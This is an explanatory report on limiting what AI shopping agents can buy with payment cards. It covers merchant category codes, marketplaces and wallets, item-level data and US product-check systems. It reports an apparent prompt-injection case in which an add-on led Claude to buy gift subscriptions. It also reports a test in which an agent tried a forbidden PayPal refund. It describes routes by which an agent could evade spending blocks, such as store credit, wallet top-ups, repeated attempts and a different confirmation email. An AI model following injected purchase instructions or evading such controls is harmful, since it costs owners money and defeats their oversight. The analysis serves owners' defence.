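The rule changes if the same company also owns a clothing chain with a different code and lets customers spend the balance at both. The app then counts as a stored-value wallet, and the top-up needs the account funding label and probably code 6540. The agent could get a similar $100 balance in either case, but a block on 6540 would stop only the wallet top-up.

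A retailer has little reason to ask for a separate gift card code, because a code that issuers often block would cost it sales.

### Gift subscriptions and AI credits

Software companies can sell transferable value too. Anthropic used to sell gift subscriptions to Claude. According to Anthropic's *How to gift a Claude subscription*, the buyer could get a link to share with anyone. The recipient could redeem the gift on a new or existing account, according to the company's *How to redeem a Claude gift subscription*.

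Thieves bought these gifts through hijacked Claude accounts in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning*, the codes arrived immediately, so the thieves could resell them on third-party marketplaces before the account's owner noticed. PYMNTS reported that one subscriber found two $200 charges. Such charges are hard to spot because they look like normal subscription billing.

Criminals have also used stolen card details to buy AI credits. The Next Web reported that a gang used the card details of one customer of Metro Bank, a British bank, to buy more than £14,000 of Claude credits in charges of between £90 and £200. The bank blocked some of the charges but missed many, and it froze the card the day after the fraud began.

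In one case, an agent may have bought gifts its user hadn't ordered. ABC7 San Francisco's *Martinez man says his AI was hacked as fraudulent charges racked up* (2026) describes how Jason Weitzman, a former information security director, found charges in euros for the gifts. Two charges, totaling about $315, went through. Weitzman said that an add-on had told Claude to buy the gifts with payment details stored on his computer. Anthropic said the charges appeared to stem from a compromise of his device, not the Claude app. Both explanations could be true, but only Weitzman's suggests that Claude made the purchases.

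Chase rejected Weitzman's claim. He said the bank treated a receipt from Claude as proof that he had authorised the charges. Chase said the payment came from his usual internet address, which is weak evidence when an agent may have made the payment, because an agent on the owner's computer normally has the same address. Anthropic refunded him after the television station contacted the company.

A category block isn't much help here. Visa gives the example of a company that sells downloadable software under code 5817 or 5818. If an AI company uses one of these codes, blocking that code could also stop payment for the subscription the agent runs on.

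A seller can block every new purchase of a product, whatever card the agent has, by withdrawing it from sale. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic had made gift subscriptions unavailable to all buyers, with no date for their return. People can still redeem existing gifts for up to 365 days after purchase.

OpenAI, by contrast, has begun to offer ChatGPT credits as gifts. Under the November 2026 terms in *Gifting credits in ChatGPT*, the buyer gets a single-use link that anyone with an eligible account in the same currency can redeem. Entering a recipient's email address doesn't reserve the gift for that person. OpenAI also states in the terms that the credits are not gift cards or stored-value products and have no cash value.

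That description makes little practical difference to an owner whose agent has sent the link to a stranger. Recipients on some plans can spend the credits on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they could pay for another agent's work. But the credits are less flexible than a typical gift card because the recipient must redeem them within 30 days and, in most countries, use them within 12 months.

An owner who discovers the purchase can't cancel the link. If nobody has used it, the owner can redeem the credits on their own eligible account, or wait for OpenAI to refund the card after 30 days. Waiting is risky if the agent has shared the link. Once somebody has redeemed the credits, OpenAI normally gives no refund, though it may refund a confirmed unauthorised payment.

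### Refunds that become stored value

An agent can also end up with stored value without buying any. Suppose it orders a $200 chair from a furniture shop on its allowlist, cancels the order, and accepts store credit instead of a refund to the owner's card. The agent now has a balance that works much like a gift card. The issuer sees only the payment to the furniture shop and has no second payment to decline.

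The agent might choose store credit for an innocent reason. Some shops issue it faster than a card refund or add a small bonus, so an agent told to get the best deal could reasonably accept it.

Retailers' own safeguards may allow a purchase to be refunded to a gift card. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop whose customer service agent had to send refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The rule is meant to stop thieves from diverting refunds. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to do so.

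The researchers then added a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. With the check in place, the agent refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a person. The program would still allow a refund to a gift card, because the shop's rule allows it. The check protects the shop and its customers from fraud, but it would need a stricter rule to protect someone whose shopping agent asks for store credit.

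The retailer could solve the problem by sending refunds only to the card that paid for the order. The owner can also look for cancelled orders that have no matching refund on the card statement. The spending cap still limits the loss, because the price of the chair counted towards it.

### Marketplaces and wallets

A marketplace takes payments for many sellers, and the issuer sees the marketplace's code instead of each seller's. Visa lets a marketplace that sells several kinds of goods use 5262, a general code for marketplaces. Customers may also be able to pay several sellers at once, so if an agent buys a $15 phone case from one seller and a $200 gift card from another, the issuer may see a single $215 payment under 5262.

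An issuer can sometimes identify a gift card seller by the merchant's name. A marketplace may add the seller's name after its own, but Visa doesn't require this. If the seller's name appears, the issuer could decline payments to known gift card sellers without blocking the whole marketplace.

A marketplace could also ask its acquirer for an additional code for gift cards and charge for them separately. According to Visa's *Beyond the Acquirer* (2024), the acquirer remains responsible for the marketplaces, payment facilitators and wallet operators it works with. The acquirer therefore has a reason to correct wrong codes, but a marketplace that sells gift cards under 5262 may be following the rules.

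Some websites introduce buyers to sellers but leave the sellers to arrange their own payments. Visa doesn't treat these sites as marketplaces, so each seller has its own code. On such a site, a block on code 6540 could stop a payment to a gift card specialist but still let the agent buy a phone case from another seller.

Digital wallets can be easier to block than marketplaces, because Visa requires many of them to use a financial code when a customer adds money.

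| How the wallet takes money from the card | Code the issuer sees |
|---|---|
| Passes the card details to the seller, as many phone wallets do | The seller's code |
| Adds money to a balance that the customer must fill before spending | 6540, 4829 or 6012, depending on the wallet |
| Adds money to a balance in advance, in a wallet that can also charge the card at the time of purchase | 6051 |
| Charges the card for the exact purchase, in the same kind of wallet | The seller's code |

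The agent card's issuer has to stop the money before it reaches the wallet's balance. Once it is there, the wallet pays sellers itself, and the issuer no longer sees what the agent buys. Some wallets also attach their own prepaid Visa card to the balance, and the agent could use that card at other shops.

An owner who wants to prevent top-ups should block all four codes in the table, even if the agent can use only one wallet. A wallet that uses 6540 today may later add the option to charge the card at the time of purchase. Visa would then reclassify the wallet, and its top-ups would move to 6051.

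These rules help only if the wallet follows them. Even then, if the agent uses the wallet to buy a gift card from a supermarket, the issuer still sees the supermarket's code, which doesn't identify the purchase as a gift card.

### Mistaken and outdated codes

Suppose a greeting card shop starts selling gift cards online, and after two years they make up most of its sales. On Visa's network, the shop's merchant code should change from 5947 to 6540. If nobody tells the acquirer, payments may still carry the old code and get through a block on stored value.

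The acquirer or payment facilitator can correct the code. If a facilitator signed up the seller, the acquirer has to join the contract only when the seller's annual Visa sales pass $1 million, according to Visa's guide. A new gift card website might therefore operate for some time with only the facilitator looking closely at its business.

Visa requires extra words in a merchant's name if the name doesn't fit the code. A car park called John's Farm, for example, has to appear as "John's Farm Parking". This makes some payments easier to recognise, but it wouldn't help with a gift card seller whose name and outdated code both suggest greeting cards.

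An owner who notices a wrong code can report it to the card provider, but shouldn't wait for a correction. If the provider allows it, the owner can block the seller by name.

There doesn't seem to be a good public estimate of how many merchant codes are wrong. Employers' procedures for dealing with wrong codes show that mistakes happen, but not how often. Even a reliable overall error rate might not be accurate for gift card sellers, because their businesses can change quickly and they may have a reason to avoid code 6540.

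### False codes and how networks find them

Some sellers deliberately misdescribe their business. They may want to avoid the higher fees for risky categories or hide gambling where it is illegal. A gift card seller could also gain sales by avoiding a code that many issuers decline.

An investigator can check a seller's website, make a test purchase or visit its premises. A test purchase is probably the most useful check for a suspected gift card seller, but making one at every merchant would cost too much.

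Payment records can help investigators decide which merchants to check. *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions* (Yeh, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for this developed at Visa Research. The records used ran from January 2017 to June 2019 and covered 71,668 merchants in 56 categories and about 434 million customers.

The model used ten daily figures for each merchant, such as the number and value of approved and declined payments. Payment patterns differ by type of business, with grocery shops often busiest at weekends and hotels in the holidays. The model also used the number of customers each merchant shared with others, because people who visit a cinema may also eat at restaurants nearby.

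The model's first choice matched the recorded category for about 81% of merchants, and the recorded category was among its top five choices for about 95%. A simpler statistical model that used only the daily figures got about 55% right on its first choice.

To test whether the model could find dishonest merchants, the researchers gave false categories to a random 10% of the merchants in the test group. They then flagged every merchant whose stated category was not among the model's ten most likely. This caught 81% of the false categories. Of the 1,455 merchants flagged, 291 had the right category.

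A smaller share of the model's flags would be correct if false codes were rarer. If 1% of 100,000 merchants had false codes and the model made errors at the same rates, it would correctly flag about 810 merchants and wrongly flag about 2,230, so only about one flag in four would be correct. The flags could still be useful if investigators had time to check them all.

Dishonest sellers would also be harder to catch than the test suggests. The researchers chose false categories at random, so a hospital might have been labelled a fast-food restaurant. A dishonest seller would probably choose something more plausible. The model also can't detect gift card purchases at a supermarket, because the supermarket's code is correct.

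Yeh and colleagues said in 2020 that they were adding the model to Visa's fraud detection system. The 2020 figures don't show how accurate current checks are, and newer systems may be considerably better.

False merchant descriptions can also lead to criminal charges. In 2021, a US federal jury convicted Hamid Akhavan and Ruben Weigand of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. They had helped a marijuana delivery company take more than $150 million in card payments through sham merchants that appeared to sell goods such as face cream and dog products. Akhavan received 30 months in prison and Weigand 15. The same kind of deception could defeat a category block on stored value, although this case didn't involve gift cards.

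The networks penalize the acquirer first, since it has agreed to follow their rules. Visa can fine an acquirer for breaking its rules and bar a merchant from its network. Mastercard requires acquirers to use a shared list called MATCH to report merchants they drop for serious reasons, including processing another business's sales as their own. An entry normally stays on the list for five years and can make it very hard for the merchant to find another acquirer. A gift card shop with an innocent mistake in its code would probably just have to correct it.

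### How many gift card purchases would a block stop?

An owner can estimate a block's coverage, the proportion of gift card purchases it would stop, by adding up the results for each type of seller:

coverage = (share of gift card sales × chance of a blocked code for seller type 1) + (the same for type 2) + …

The numbers in this example are invented. The narrow block covers merchant codes 4829, 6012, 6051 and 6540. The wide block also covers the codes for supermarkets, department stores and marketplaces. The last column describes a household agent's legitimate purchases.

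| Seller | Share of gift card sales | Chance that the narrow block applies | Chance that the wide block applies | Legitimate purchases per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets and department stores | 40% | 0% | 95% | 40 |
| Marketplaces | 25% | 0% | 60% | 20 |
| Brands' own websites | 15% | 0% | 0% | 14 |
| Gift card specialists | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Banks | 5% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Shops that sell no gift cards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25 |

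Some of the chances are below 100% because sellers of the same type can have different codes. For example, a marketplace might have the code for its best-selling line, and a gift card specialist might have an outdated retail code.

The narrow block covers 17%, with 12 percentage points from specialists (15% × 80%) and 5 from banks. The wide block adds 38 points from supermarkets and department stores and 15 from marketplaces, for a total of 70%.

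Correcting every specialist's code would raise the narrow block's coverage by only three percentage points, to 20%. In this example, a separate code for gift cards sold at ordinary shops would help much more than better enforcement against wrong codes.

The wide block stops so many legitimate purchases that few households would keep the agent. Of 100 legitimate purchases, it stops 51: 38 at supermarkets and department stores, 12 at marketplaces and one payment to a bank. The narrow block stops only the bank payment.

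The trade-off looks even worse if gift card attempts are rare. Suppose the agent tries to buy one gift card for every 1,000 legitimate purchases. Compared with the narrow block, the wide one would stop 500 more legitimate purchases and, on average, 0.53 more gift card purchases. That is roughly 940 legitimate purchases blocked for each extra gift card purchase stopped.

Coverage also falls if the agent tries again elsewhere. If it makes three attempts and chooses a seller independently each time, in proportion to the shares in the table, the wide block would stop all three about 34% of the time (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70) and the narrow block about 0.5% of the time. An agent that learned from its first declined payment could get through more often.

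The wide block makes more sense for an office-supplies agent. If 90 of its 100 purchases are from stationery shops and 10 from marketplaces, the wide block would stop only six legitimate purchases. An allowlist of the stationery code and the marketplaces' codes would stop none, and would also prevent the agent from buying gift cards on most brands' own websites.

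## Why the issuer does not see the products before approving

A product block would avoid most of that trade-off, because it could decline a supermarket gift card and still approve the groceries. But the issuer normally has to approve or decline a payment before it knows what is in the basket. If a shop sends a list of items, it does so after the approval, and for purchases on consumer cards shops usually don't send one.

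### What an authorization request contains

Lithic, a company that runs card programmes for other businesses, can forward each request to its customer's own server for a decision. According to Lithic's *Auth Stream Access (ASA)*, the main details are:

- the amount, in the shop's currency and the cardholder's, with any fees or cash back
- the transaction type, such as a purchase or a balance inquiry
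- the merchant's name, identification number and category code
- the merchant's location
- how the shop received the card details, and whether the card and its holder were present
- a fraud risk score from the network, from 0 to 999.

Some of these fields are less informative than they sound. An online shop may send a web address or phone number in place of its city. Visa allows 25 characters for the merchant's name, so merchants with longer names have to abbreviate. An airline may use part of that space to describe a purchase, such as duty-free goods, and other merchants may add an order number, but Visa doesn't require a supermarket to add "gift card".

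Suppose an agent places two orders on the website of a supermarket called Greenfield Market, one for a $200 gift card and one for $200 of groceries.

| Field | Gift card | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $200.00 | $200.00 |
| Merchant name | GREENFIELD MARKET | GREENFIELD MARKET |
| Location | Columbus, Ohio | Columbus, Ohio |
| Category code | 5411 | 5411 |
| Transaction type | Purchase | Purchase |
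| Items | Not sent | Not sent |

A round total is a clue that the order is for a gift card. If the cents in grocery totals are evenly spread, only about one basket in 100 comes to a whole number of dollars. An owner with their own server could decline supermarket payments of exactly $25, $50, $100 or $200 and rarely block a food order. But the rule would fail if the agent added a grocery item that changed the total.

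The server can't wait for someone to look up the order. Lithic declines the payment if it gets no answer within six seconds, and recommends answering within three because the shop or its acquirer may stop waiting.

### Levels 1, 2 and 3

Card networks sort payment data into three levels. Mastercard's *Level 2 and 3 Data* defines them by how much each one adds:

| Level | What it adds | For the $200 gift card |
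|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date, card number and total | 9 March, $200 |
| 2 | Customer reference, invoice number and sales tax | Invoice 4471, no tax |
| 3 | Details of each item | "Gift card", quantity 1, $200 each |

Level 3 data is the most detailed product data that card networks carry. Its main fields for each item are a description, the merchant's product code, a commodity code (a number from a standard classification of goods), the quantity and the unit price.

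The commodity code may be missing or inconsistent, although it looks like the best field for recognising gift cards because software can match a number more reliably than a description. Visa requires the code for Level 3, but Mastercard makes it optional, according to J.P. Morgan's *Level 2 and Level 3 data*. Merchants can also choose between classifications, as Stripe's *Payment line items* explains, so two shops might give the same gift card different numbers.

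Descriptions are limited to 26 characters on Visa and 35 on Mastercard, according to *level3DataItems*, a technical guide from the payment company BlueSnap. If Greenfield Market sells a "Harbour Street Coffee House Gift Card" and its processor cuts the name at the limit, the Visa record would read "Harbour Street Coffee Hous", which an owner could easily take for a bag of coffee. The Mastercard record would read "Harbour Street Coffee House Gift Ca", which is much easier to recognise as a gift card.

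The record of a long order can omit items. Visa accepts up to 998 lines per payment, according to J.P. Morgan. The processor Checkout.com accepts only 50 and ignores the rest, according to its *Submit Level 2 or Level 3 data* (2026), so a gift card listed 51st would not appear in the record.

### Sent with the request, received at settlement

The issuer probably can't check the items before approving a purchase, even if the merchant sends item details, known as Level 3 data, in the authorization request. J.P. Morgan, which processes card payments for merchants, accepts the data in that request but states that the card brand receives it at settlement, when the banks pay each other.

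The merchant's request to its processor and the processor's request to the network are separate messages. For the gift card, the steps would be:

1. Greenfield Market sends J.P. Morgan the card number, the $200 total and the item, "Gift card".
2. J.P. Morgan keeps the item details and asks the network for approval of a $200 payment.
3. The issuer approves. On Visa and Mastercard, the reply also tells the merchant whether the card can accept Level 3 data.
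4. Greenfield Market captures the payment, which means that it instructs J.P. Morgan to collect the $200.
5. At settlement, J.P. Morgan sends the item details to the network, if the card is eligible.

J.P. Morgan would therefore know about the gift card before the issuer answered. But it works for the shop and doesn't have the owner's list of forbidden products, so it has no reason to stop the sale.

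Issuers face the same delay. According to Lithic's *Enhanced Commercial Data (L2/L3)*, Lithic gets product-level data from Mastercard's clearing records, so its customers can see the items only after the payment clears. Fuel cards are a partial exception because Lithic also receives the driver and vehicle numbers at authorization, and the request can include a restriction code, such as fuel only.

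A card network can carry extra purchase details before approval if it has designed the message to include them, as with fuel cards. Some benefit and health card systems also check the products themselves. An approval request from an ordinary shop doesn't include a list of products.

### Why many purchases have no useful item record

Whether the issuer receives item details depends largely on the type of card. Visa and Mastercard accept these details only on eligible cards, which are mostly commercial ones, while Discover accepts them on any card. According to Lithic, merchants typically send the details only for commercial cards, because doing so can reduce their interchange, the fee that goes to the card's issuer on each sale. If a merchant sends them for an ineligible card, J.P. Morgan and Checkout.com don't pass them on.

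The discount also depends on the merchant's type of business. According to Stripe, Mastercard gives no Level 3 discount to merchants with code 5499, so a convenience store has little reason to itemise a gift card sale. Visa excludes restaurants and fast-food shops, among others, so a coffee chain that sells its own gift cards under a restaurant code would get no discount for identifying them when the customer pays with a Visa card.

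Even where a discount is available, it may be small. TabaPay's *Commercial Enhanced Data Program 2026 Update* (2026) lists Visa's early 2026 rates for small-business cards. On the lowest tier, interchange on a $200 sale was $5.40 with Level 2 data and $4.90 with Level 3. A shop with few business customers might not rebuild its checkout to save 50 cents on an occasional order.

Merchants have complained about the work and the cost. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *MPC Hill Blast* quotes a consultant who found that most of the small and mid-size merchants they advised were struggling with Visa's new data programme. The coalition lobbies against card fees, so it has an interest in publicising these problems, but the rules are demanding. The items, tax, shipping and discounts have to add up to the amount paid, and J.P. Morgan rejects Visa payments when they don't.

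Merchants may also be reluctant to share what their customers buy, though the evidence for this is indirect. Merchants worry that agents make it harder to collect customer data and recommend products, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. A retailer that values this data probably doesn't want to give it to banks for nothing.

Privacy is another plausible reason, though J.P. Morgan and Lithic attribute the limits to card type and fees. A grocery list can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a religion. If every shop sent the issuer a list of the items in each purchase, banks would learn far more about their customers than they need to stop a few gift card purchases. This objection is stronger for a household's card than for one that a company gives an agent to buy office supplies.

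Some records don't identify the product. Priority Commerce's *Level II/III Data*, a guide for merchants, warns against descriptions such as "Product", "Item" and "Misc". Priority Commerce also has a tool that fills in the data automatically for eligible company cards, but automatic entries are useful only if they come from the actual order. The amounts in a line reading "Item, 1, $200" could add up correctly without showing that the product was a gift card.

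The basket can also change after approval. For example, a supermarket may run out of salmon and substitute trout. Stripe lets merchants change the items when they capture the payment. At Checkout.com, the item details in the capture request override the earlier ones. If a merchant captures only part of the payment and leaves out the item details, Checkout.com sends no item details to the network, even if the merchant supplied them at the start.

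A check before approval would therefore also have to cover later changes. The shop should be able to substitute trout for salmon without a new approval, but it would need one before adding a gift card.

### Visa's programme for better records

Visa has tried to fix the vague descriptions through its Commercial Enhanced Data Program, which offers merchants lower interchange for accurate product-level data on US commercial card purchases. According to Stripe's *Understand the Visa Commercial Enhanced Data Program (CEDP)*, the programme replaced Visa's Level 3 discounts in October 2025 and also covers small-business credit cards, which had qualified only for Level 2.

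In April 2026, Visa ended its Level 2 discounts too, except for commercial fuel purchases, according to Merchant Cost Consulting's *Credit Card Merchant Fees*. Until then, a merchant could get a discount by sending summary details such as the sales tax. It now has to list the items or pay the ordinary rate.

Merchants must submit the data within 96 hours of authorization, according to Priority Commerce. They also pay a fee of 0.05%, or 10 cents on a $200 sale. Visa gives the discount immediately to merchants whose data it has verified as reliable. Others pay the ordinary rate at first, and Visa adjusts it if the data passes a later review. In March 2026, Visa cut the expected time for this adjustment from 10–15 days to 7–12.

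Since February 2026, Visa has removed merchants from the programme if their data is consistently poor, and they still pay the 0.05% fee on any item data they send, according to TabaPay. Crowdfund Insider's *Verisave, Fee Navigator, Optimized Payments Create Compliance Tool For Visa’s CEDP* (2026) reported that many companies had lost their verified status after Visa's AI audits found placeholder or auto-filled data. The article was about a tool for merchants with this problem, so it may overstate how common the problem is.

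These rules should make item records more useful to later reviewers, such as the Maryland auditors. But Visa checks the records after the sale, to decide whether the merchant deserves a discount. A merchant that accurately reports "Gift card, 1, $200" has met Visa's requirements.

### A gift code on Monday and an item record by Friday

Suppose the agent uses an eligible Visa card to order the $200 gift card from Greenfield Market at 10:00 on a Monday, and the shop emails the code five minutes later. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, shops normally capture a payment within 24 hours of approval, though hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days.

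| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The issuer approves $200 at a supermarket |
| Monday, 10:05 | The gift card code arrives, and anyone who has it can spend the balance |
| By Tuesday, 10:00 | The shop has probably captured the payment |
| Friday, 10:00 | Visa's 96-hour deadline for product-level data |
| Tuesday to Sunday of the next week | Visa adjusts an unverified merchant's fee, if the data is good enough and the payment settled on the first Tuesday |

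The deadline is Friday, but a shop that sends the item list with its capture request might get it to the issuer by Tuesday or Wednesday. Even then, the code would already have been usable for about a day.

The delay also gives the agent time to buy more. With a cap of $500 a day, it could spend $2,500 on gift cards from Monday to Friday morning before the owner saw the first item record.

A record that arrives after the purchase is still useful. The owner can cancel the payment card to prevent further purchases, ask the seller to freeze the gift card code, and block the shop by name. Level 3 data includes an order reference, which could help the seller find the right code before someone spends the rest of the balance.

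Cancelling the card is less useful when it is single-use, like the cards from Stripe's Link wallet described in The Paypers' *Cross River expands Stripe issuing partnership*. The agent has already used the card by the time the item record arrives, so the owner has to stop the agent from requesting another.

Since 2024, Stripe has offered a notification for new receipt data on its cards (*Adds event type for updated receipt data in Issuing transactions*, 2024). An owner could use a program that waits for this notification and freezes the card if an item's description includes "gift card" or "prepaid". The program would act hours or days sooner than a person reading the statement, but it would still have to wait for the shop to send the data.

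An order confirmation is usually faster. If the shop emails one at 10:05 to a mailbox that the agent can't edit, a program can find the words "gift card" while the gift card may still have money on it. The agent could give the shop a different email address, so the program should also compare the confirmations with the issuer's payment alerts. A $200 alert with no confirmation after ten minutes would be a good reason to freeze the payment card and contact the shop.

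### Would agent cards bring more item records?

Issuers may receive more item records for some agent cards than for ordinary consumer cards, because those agent cards count as commercial. According to Mint, the one-time virtual cards that Stripe's wallet uses for some agent purchases count as commercial, and merchants have complained to Visa and Mastercard about the higher fees. The corporate cards in PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* seem even more likely to qualify.

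The higher fees could encourage merchants to itemise, because the discount for Level 3 data will be worth more to a shop if agents with commercial cards become a noticeable share of its customers. This is an inference from the fee rules, and there don't seem to be published figures on how many agent purchases come with item records.

The improvement would probably be modest. According to Stripe, Mastercard gives its Level 3 discount only to purchasing and corporate cards, not to all commercial cards. Checkout.com lists credit and prepaid cards as eligible for the discounts in the US, so an agent's debit card probably wouldn't qualify. Office suppliers already sell to businesses and may have itemised checkouts, but supermarkets, which sell many of the gift cards that category blocks miss, have less reason to build them.

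If an agent pays with one of Stripe's one-time cards, any item record from the shop would presumably go to that card's issuer, not to the customer's bank. The purchase details in an agent token wouldn't reliably show what is being bought either, because an agent told to buy groceries can still add a gift card to the basket.

An owner can check how much item detail a particular agent card provides by counting how many of its last 50 purchases have a clear description of every item. If only five do, the owner should rely on order confirmations and a low spending cap. If 45 do, automatic alerts are worth setting up, though they would still come too late to stop the first gift card purchase.

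## Payment systems that check products at the till

A shop can check a basket itself and send the issuer the result instead of the full item list (Level 3 data). Several US payment systems already work this way. The shop sends the result with the request for approval, so the issuer gets it in time to decline the purchase.

### Health spending cards

Many US employers offer accounts that pay for medical costs with untaxed money, such as flexible spending accounts (FSAs) and health reimbursement arrangements (HRAs). These accounts often come with a debit card.

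At first, the cards relied on merchant category codes, which limited them to doctors, hospitals, pharmacies and other health care providers. They didn't work at supermarkets, even though supermarkets also sell aspirin. The cardholder had to send in a receipt for any charge that the employer couldn't match to a known cost, such as a standard prescription fee.

The IRS's *Notice 2006-69* (2006) let US employers extend employees' medical expense cards to shops with an Inventory Information Approval System (IIAS). The till compares each item's stock number with a list of eligible medical products and adds up the matches, and the card pays only that amount. In the notice's example, an employee buys $20.75 of aspirin, antacid and cold medicine along with $50 of other goods. The card pays $20.75, and the employee has to pay the rest some other way.

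The IRS requires information from an independent party, such as the shop, as proof of what a cardholder bought. It doesn't accept the cardholder's own description. An owner could apply the same rule to an agent's purchases.

Shops outside health care had a strong reason to install the system, because the cards don't work there without it. The IRS's *Notice 2007-2* gave supermarkets, discount stores, wholesale clubs and online sellers of prescription drugs until the end of 2007 to install it. It also extended the requirement to most pharmacies, since many sell a lot of non-medical goods under the pharmacy code. The pharmacies' deadline was the end of 2008, which the IRS later moved to June 30, 2009, according to PLANSPONSOR's *IRS Extends FSA Debit Card Compliance Deadline*.

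### A $60 basket with $25 of eligible goods

Suppose a cardholder with $100 in an FSA takes this basket to a supermarket that has an IIAS:

| Item | Price | On the eligible list |
|---|---|---|
| Pain relievers | $12 | Yes |
| Bandages | $8 | Yes |
| Antacid | $5 | Yes |
| Coffee shop gift card | $25 | No |
| Snacks | $10 | No |

Paya's *What is an Inventory Information Approval System (IIAS)* explains that the till recognises the health card by its first digits, using number ranges that the shop's acquirer supplies. The till then identifies $25 of eligible goods and requests approval from the issuer.

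| Information in the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Purchase total | $60 |
| Total healthcare amount | $25 |
| Product check | Done |
| Partial approval | The shop can accept it |

The shop sends the healthcare total as an additional amount alongside the purchase total, with optional subtotals for costs such as prescriptions, according to *Auto-Substantiation*, a guide from the payment processor Heartland. *Data Elements*, a technical reference from the card payment processor Galileo, lists Mastercard's IIAS indicator in data element 48, subelement 61, subfield 3. Subfield 1 shows whether the shop supports partial approval, and Visa's flag for this is in field 60.10.

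The issuer learns only that the basket contains $25 of medical goods and $35 of something else. It doesn't need to know that the $35 includes a gift card, because the card pays only for eligible items. The issuer approves $25, and the cardholder has to pay the other $35 another way or put those items back.

The outcome changes if the account is nearly empty or the shop's system is incomplete:

| Situation | Amount the card pays | Left to pay |
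|---|---|---|
| $100 in the account | $25 | $35 |
| $15 in the account | $15 | $45 |
| The till sends the full $60 but can't accept partial approval | Probably $0 | $60 |
| The supermarket has no IIAS | $0 | $60 |

/n software's *PartialAuthorization Property*, a guide for programmers, describes the third case, in which the issuer may decline the whole payment because the healthcare total is lower than the purchase total. A shop without partial approval could avoid this by charging the $25 to the health card separately.

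The check protects only the money on the health card. An agent with a second card could use it to pay the remaining $35, which includes the gift card.

### SIGIS and the pharmacy exception

The IRS defines what counts as a medical expense, but SIGIS, the Special Interest Group for IIAS Standards, maintains the list of eligible products. Card companies, retailers and other firms founded SIGIS as a non-profit. It gives its members the list and common rules for the payment messages.

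According to SIGIS's *IIAS Certification*, a merchant has to show that its tills can tell eligible goods from ineligible ones and report the amounts correctly. It can skip the technical test if SIGIS has already certified its till software with the same acquirer. The merchant must also be able to retrieve the item details for five years in case of a tax audit. If a merchant's membership ends, SIGIS takes it off the published list and notifies Visa, Mastercard and the issuers, which then decline health card payments there.

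The product list needs regular updates. Merchants have to download and apply a new version at least every 30 days, according to FSI's *SIG-IS Eligible Product List Access*, a help page for merchants. In a review announced in December 2024, a committee clarified the criteria in almost every category and made larger changes for products such as fibre and electrolyte drinks (SIGIS, 2024). New kinds of business also need new rules. SIGIS's *Telehealth Merchant Certification* (2026) extended the scheme to some companies that offer remote medical visits.

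Pharmacies can skip the product check at any location where eligible medical items made up at least 90% of gross receipts in the previous tax year. A location with $2 million in annual sales could therefore sell up to $200,000 of other goods, including gift cards, without checking baskets. The cardholder will generally need to send in a receipt, according to SIGIS's *Cardholder*, but somebody may have spent the gift card by then.

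NMI's *FSA/HSA*, a payment gateway's guide, lists separate indicator values for shops that check products, shops that don't, and pharmacies with the 90% exemption. The value is a setting in the shop's account, so an issuer that receives "verified" knows that the shop has a product check but still relies on the shop to have listed its products correctly.

Visa's *IIAS Requirements for FSAs and HRAs* says the rule "virtually eliminates" accidental purchases of ineligible goods. Visa helped found SIGIS and gives no error rate, so this is weak evidence of how accurate the tills are. However, most supermarkets and pharmacies have used the system for many years, which is good evidence that large shops can check products before payment.

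### WIC, SNAP and fuel cards

WIC, a US programme that provides food to pregnant women, new mothers and young children, uses stricter lists. Each state agency approves specific products, identified mainly by barcode. The benefit card is credited with quantities of particular foods, such as milk and eggs, plus a dollar amount for fruit and vegetables. The till checks that a food is on the list and that the family has enough of that benefit left. The state authorises the shops and can remove any that break the rules.

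This kind of list often leaves out legitimate products. If a cereal company changes the size of its box, the new barcode may not work until the state adds it. But quantity limits would be useful for controlling agents. A card that allowed two toner cartridges a month would leave much less room for misuse than one that allowed $150 at a stationery shop.

SNAP, the largest US food benefit, covers most food for the home but excludes alcohol, household goods and most hot meals. Gift cards aren't food, so they are excluded too. By the end of 2025, the US Department of Agriculture had approved restrictions on soda and candy in 18 states, each with its own definitions, according to USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Retailer Compliance Policies* (2025). Some states began to apply these restrictions in 2026.

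Shops have struggled to turn those definitions into lists of products. The convenience store association NACS complained in *SNAP Restrictions Raise Implementation Questions* (2026) that the federal guidance doesn't clarify what "candy" or "soda" means. A customer can buy the same chocolate-covered granola bar with SNAP in Idaho and Louisiana but not in Oklahoma, according to Brown and Muradyants (2026), two lawyers who write about food and drink. CSP Daily News reported that the restrictions cover more than 21,000 items. The food industry association FMI asked officials to check the barcode lists that retailers had built themselves. Courts can also change the rules. A federal judge threw out the approval of Colorado's restriction in June 2026, according to USDA.

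Groups that represent retailers estimated that the restrictions would cost shops $1.6 billion at first and $759 million a year afterwards, according to Fortune's *5 states to ban soda, candy, other snacks from SNAP recipients* (2025). Shops have a 90-day grace period in each state before federal compliance checks begin, according to NACS's *FNS Releases SNAP Clarifications on Retailer Compliance* (2025). A shop can lose its right to accept SNAP after a second offence, and FMI wants that penalty to apply only to deliberate violations.

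In an early study of ten states, *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases*, Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas (2026) estimated that the restrictions cut the average SNAP household's soda purchases by 13%. The effect lasted for up to two months after the restrictions began. Purchases fell by 18.5% among households that spend more on food than their benefits cover, although these households could have bought soda with their own money.

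Households can still legally buy soda with cash, so the study measured changes in shopping habits, not the accuracy of the block. It doesn't show that the tills missed 87% of soda purchases. Some people apparently didn't think soda was worth paying for separately. An agent told to buy a gift card may be more persistent than those shoppers if it has another card.

Fuel cards are a commercial example. A company can limit its drivers' cards to certain types of product, such as fuel only, and the pump or till refuses anything else. The card network defines the restriction codes, the company chooses which to apply, and the fuel station and issuer enforce them. Mastercard approval requests can also include separate information on fuel and other purchases, according to Galileo.

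There don't seem to be good public figures on how often stations report the wrong product. Even when the report is correct, a driver with a fuel-only card can fill a friend's car. Similarly, an agent could buy an approved product and have it delivered to the wrong person.

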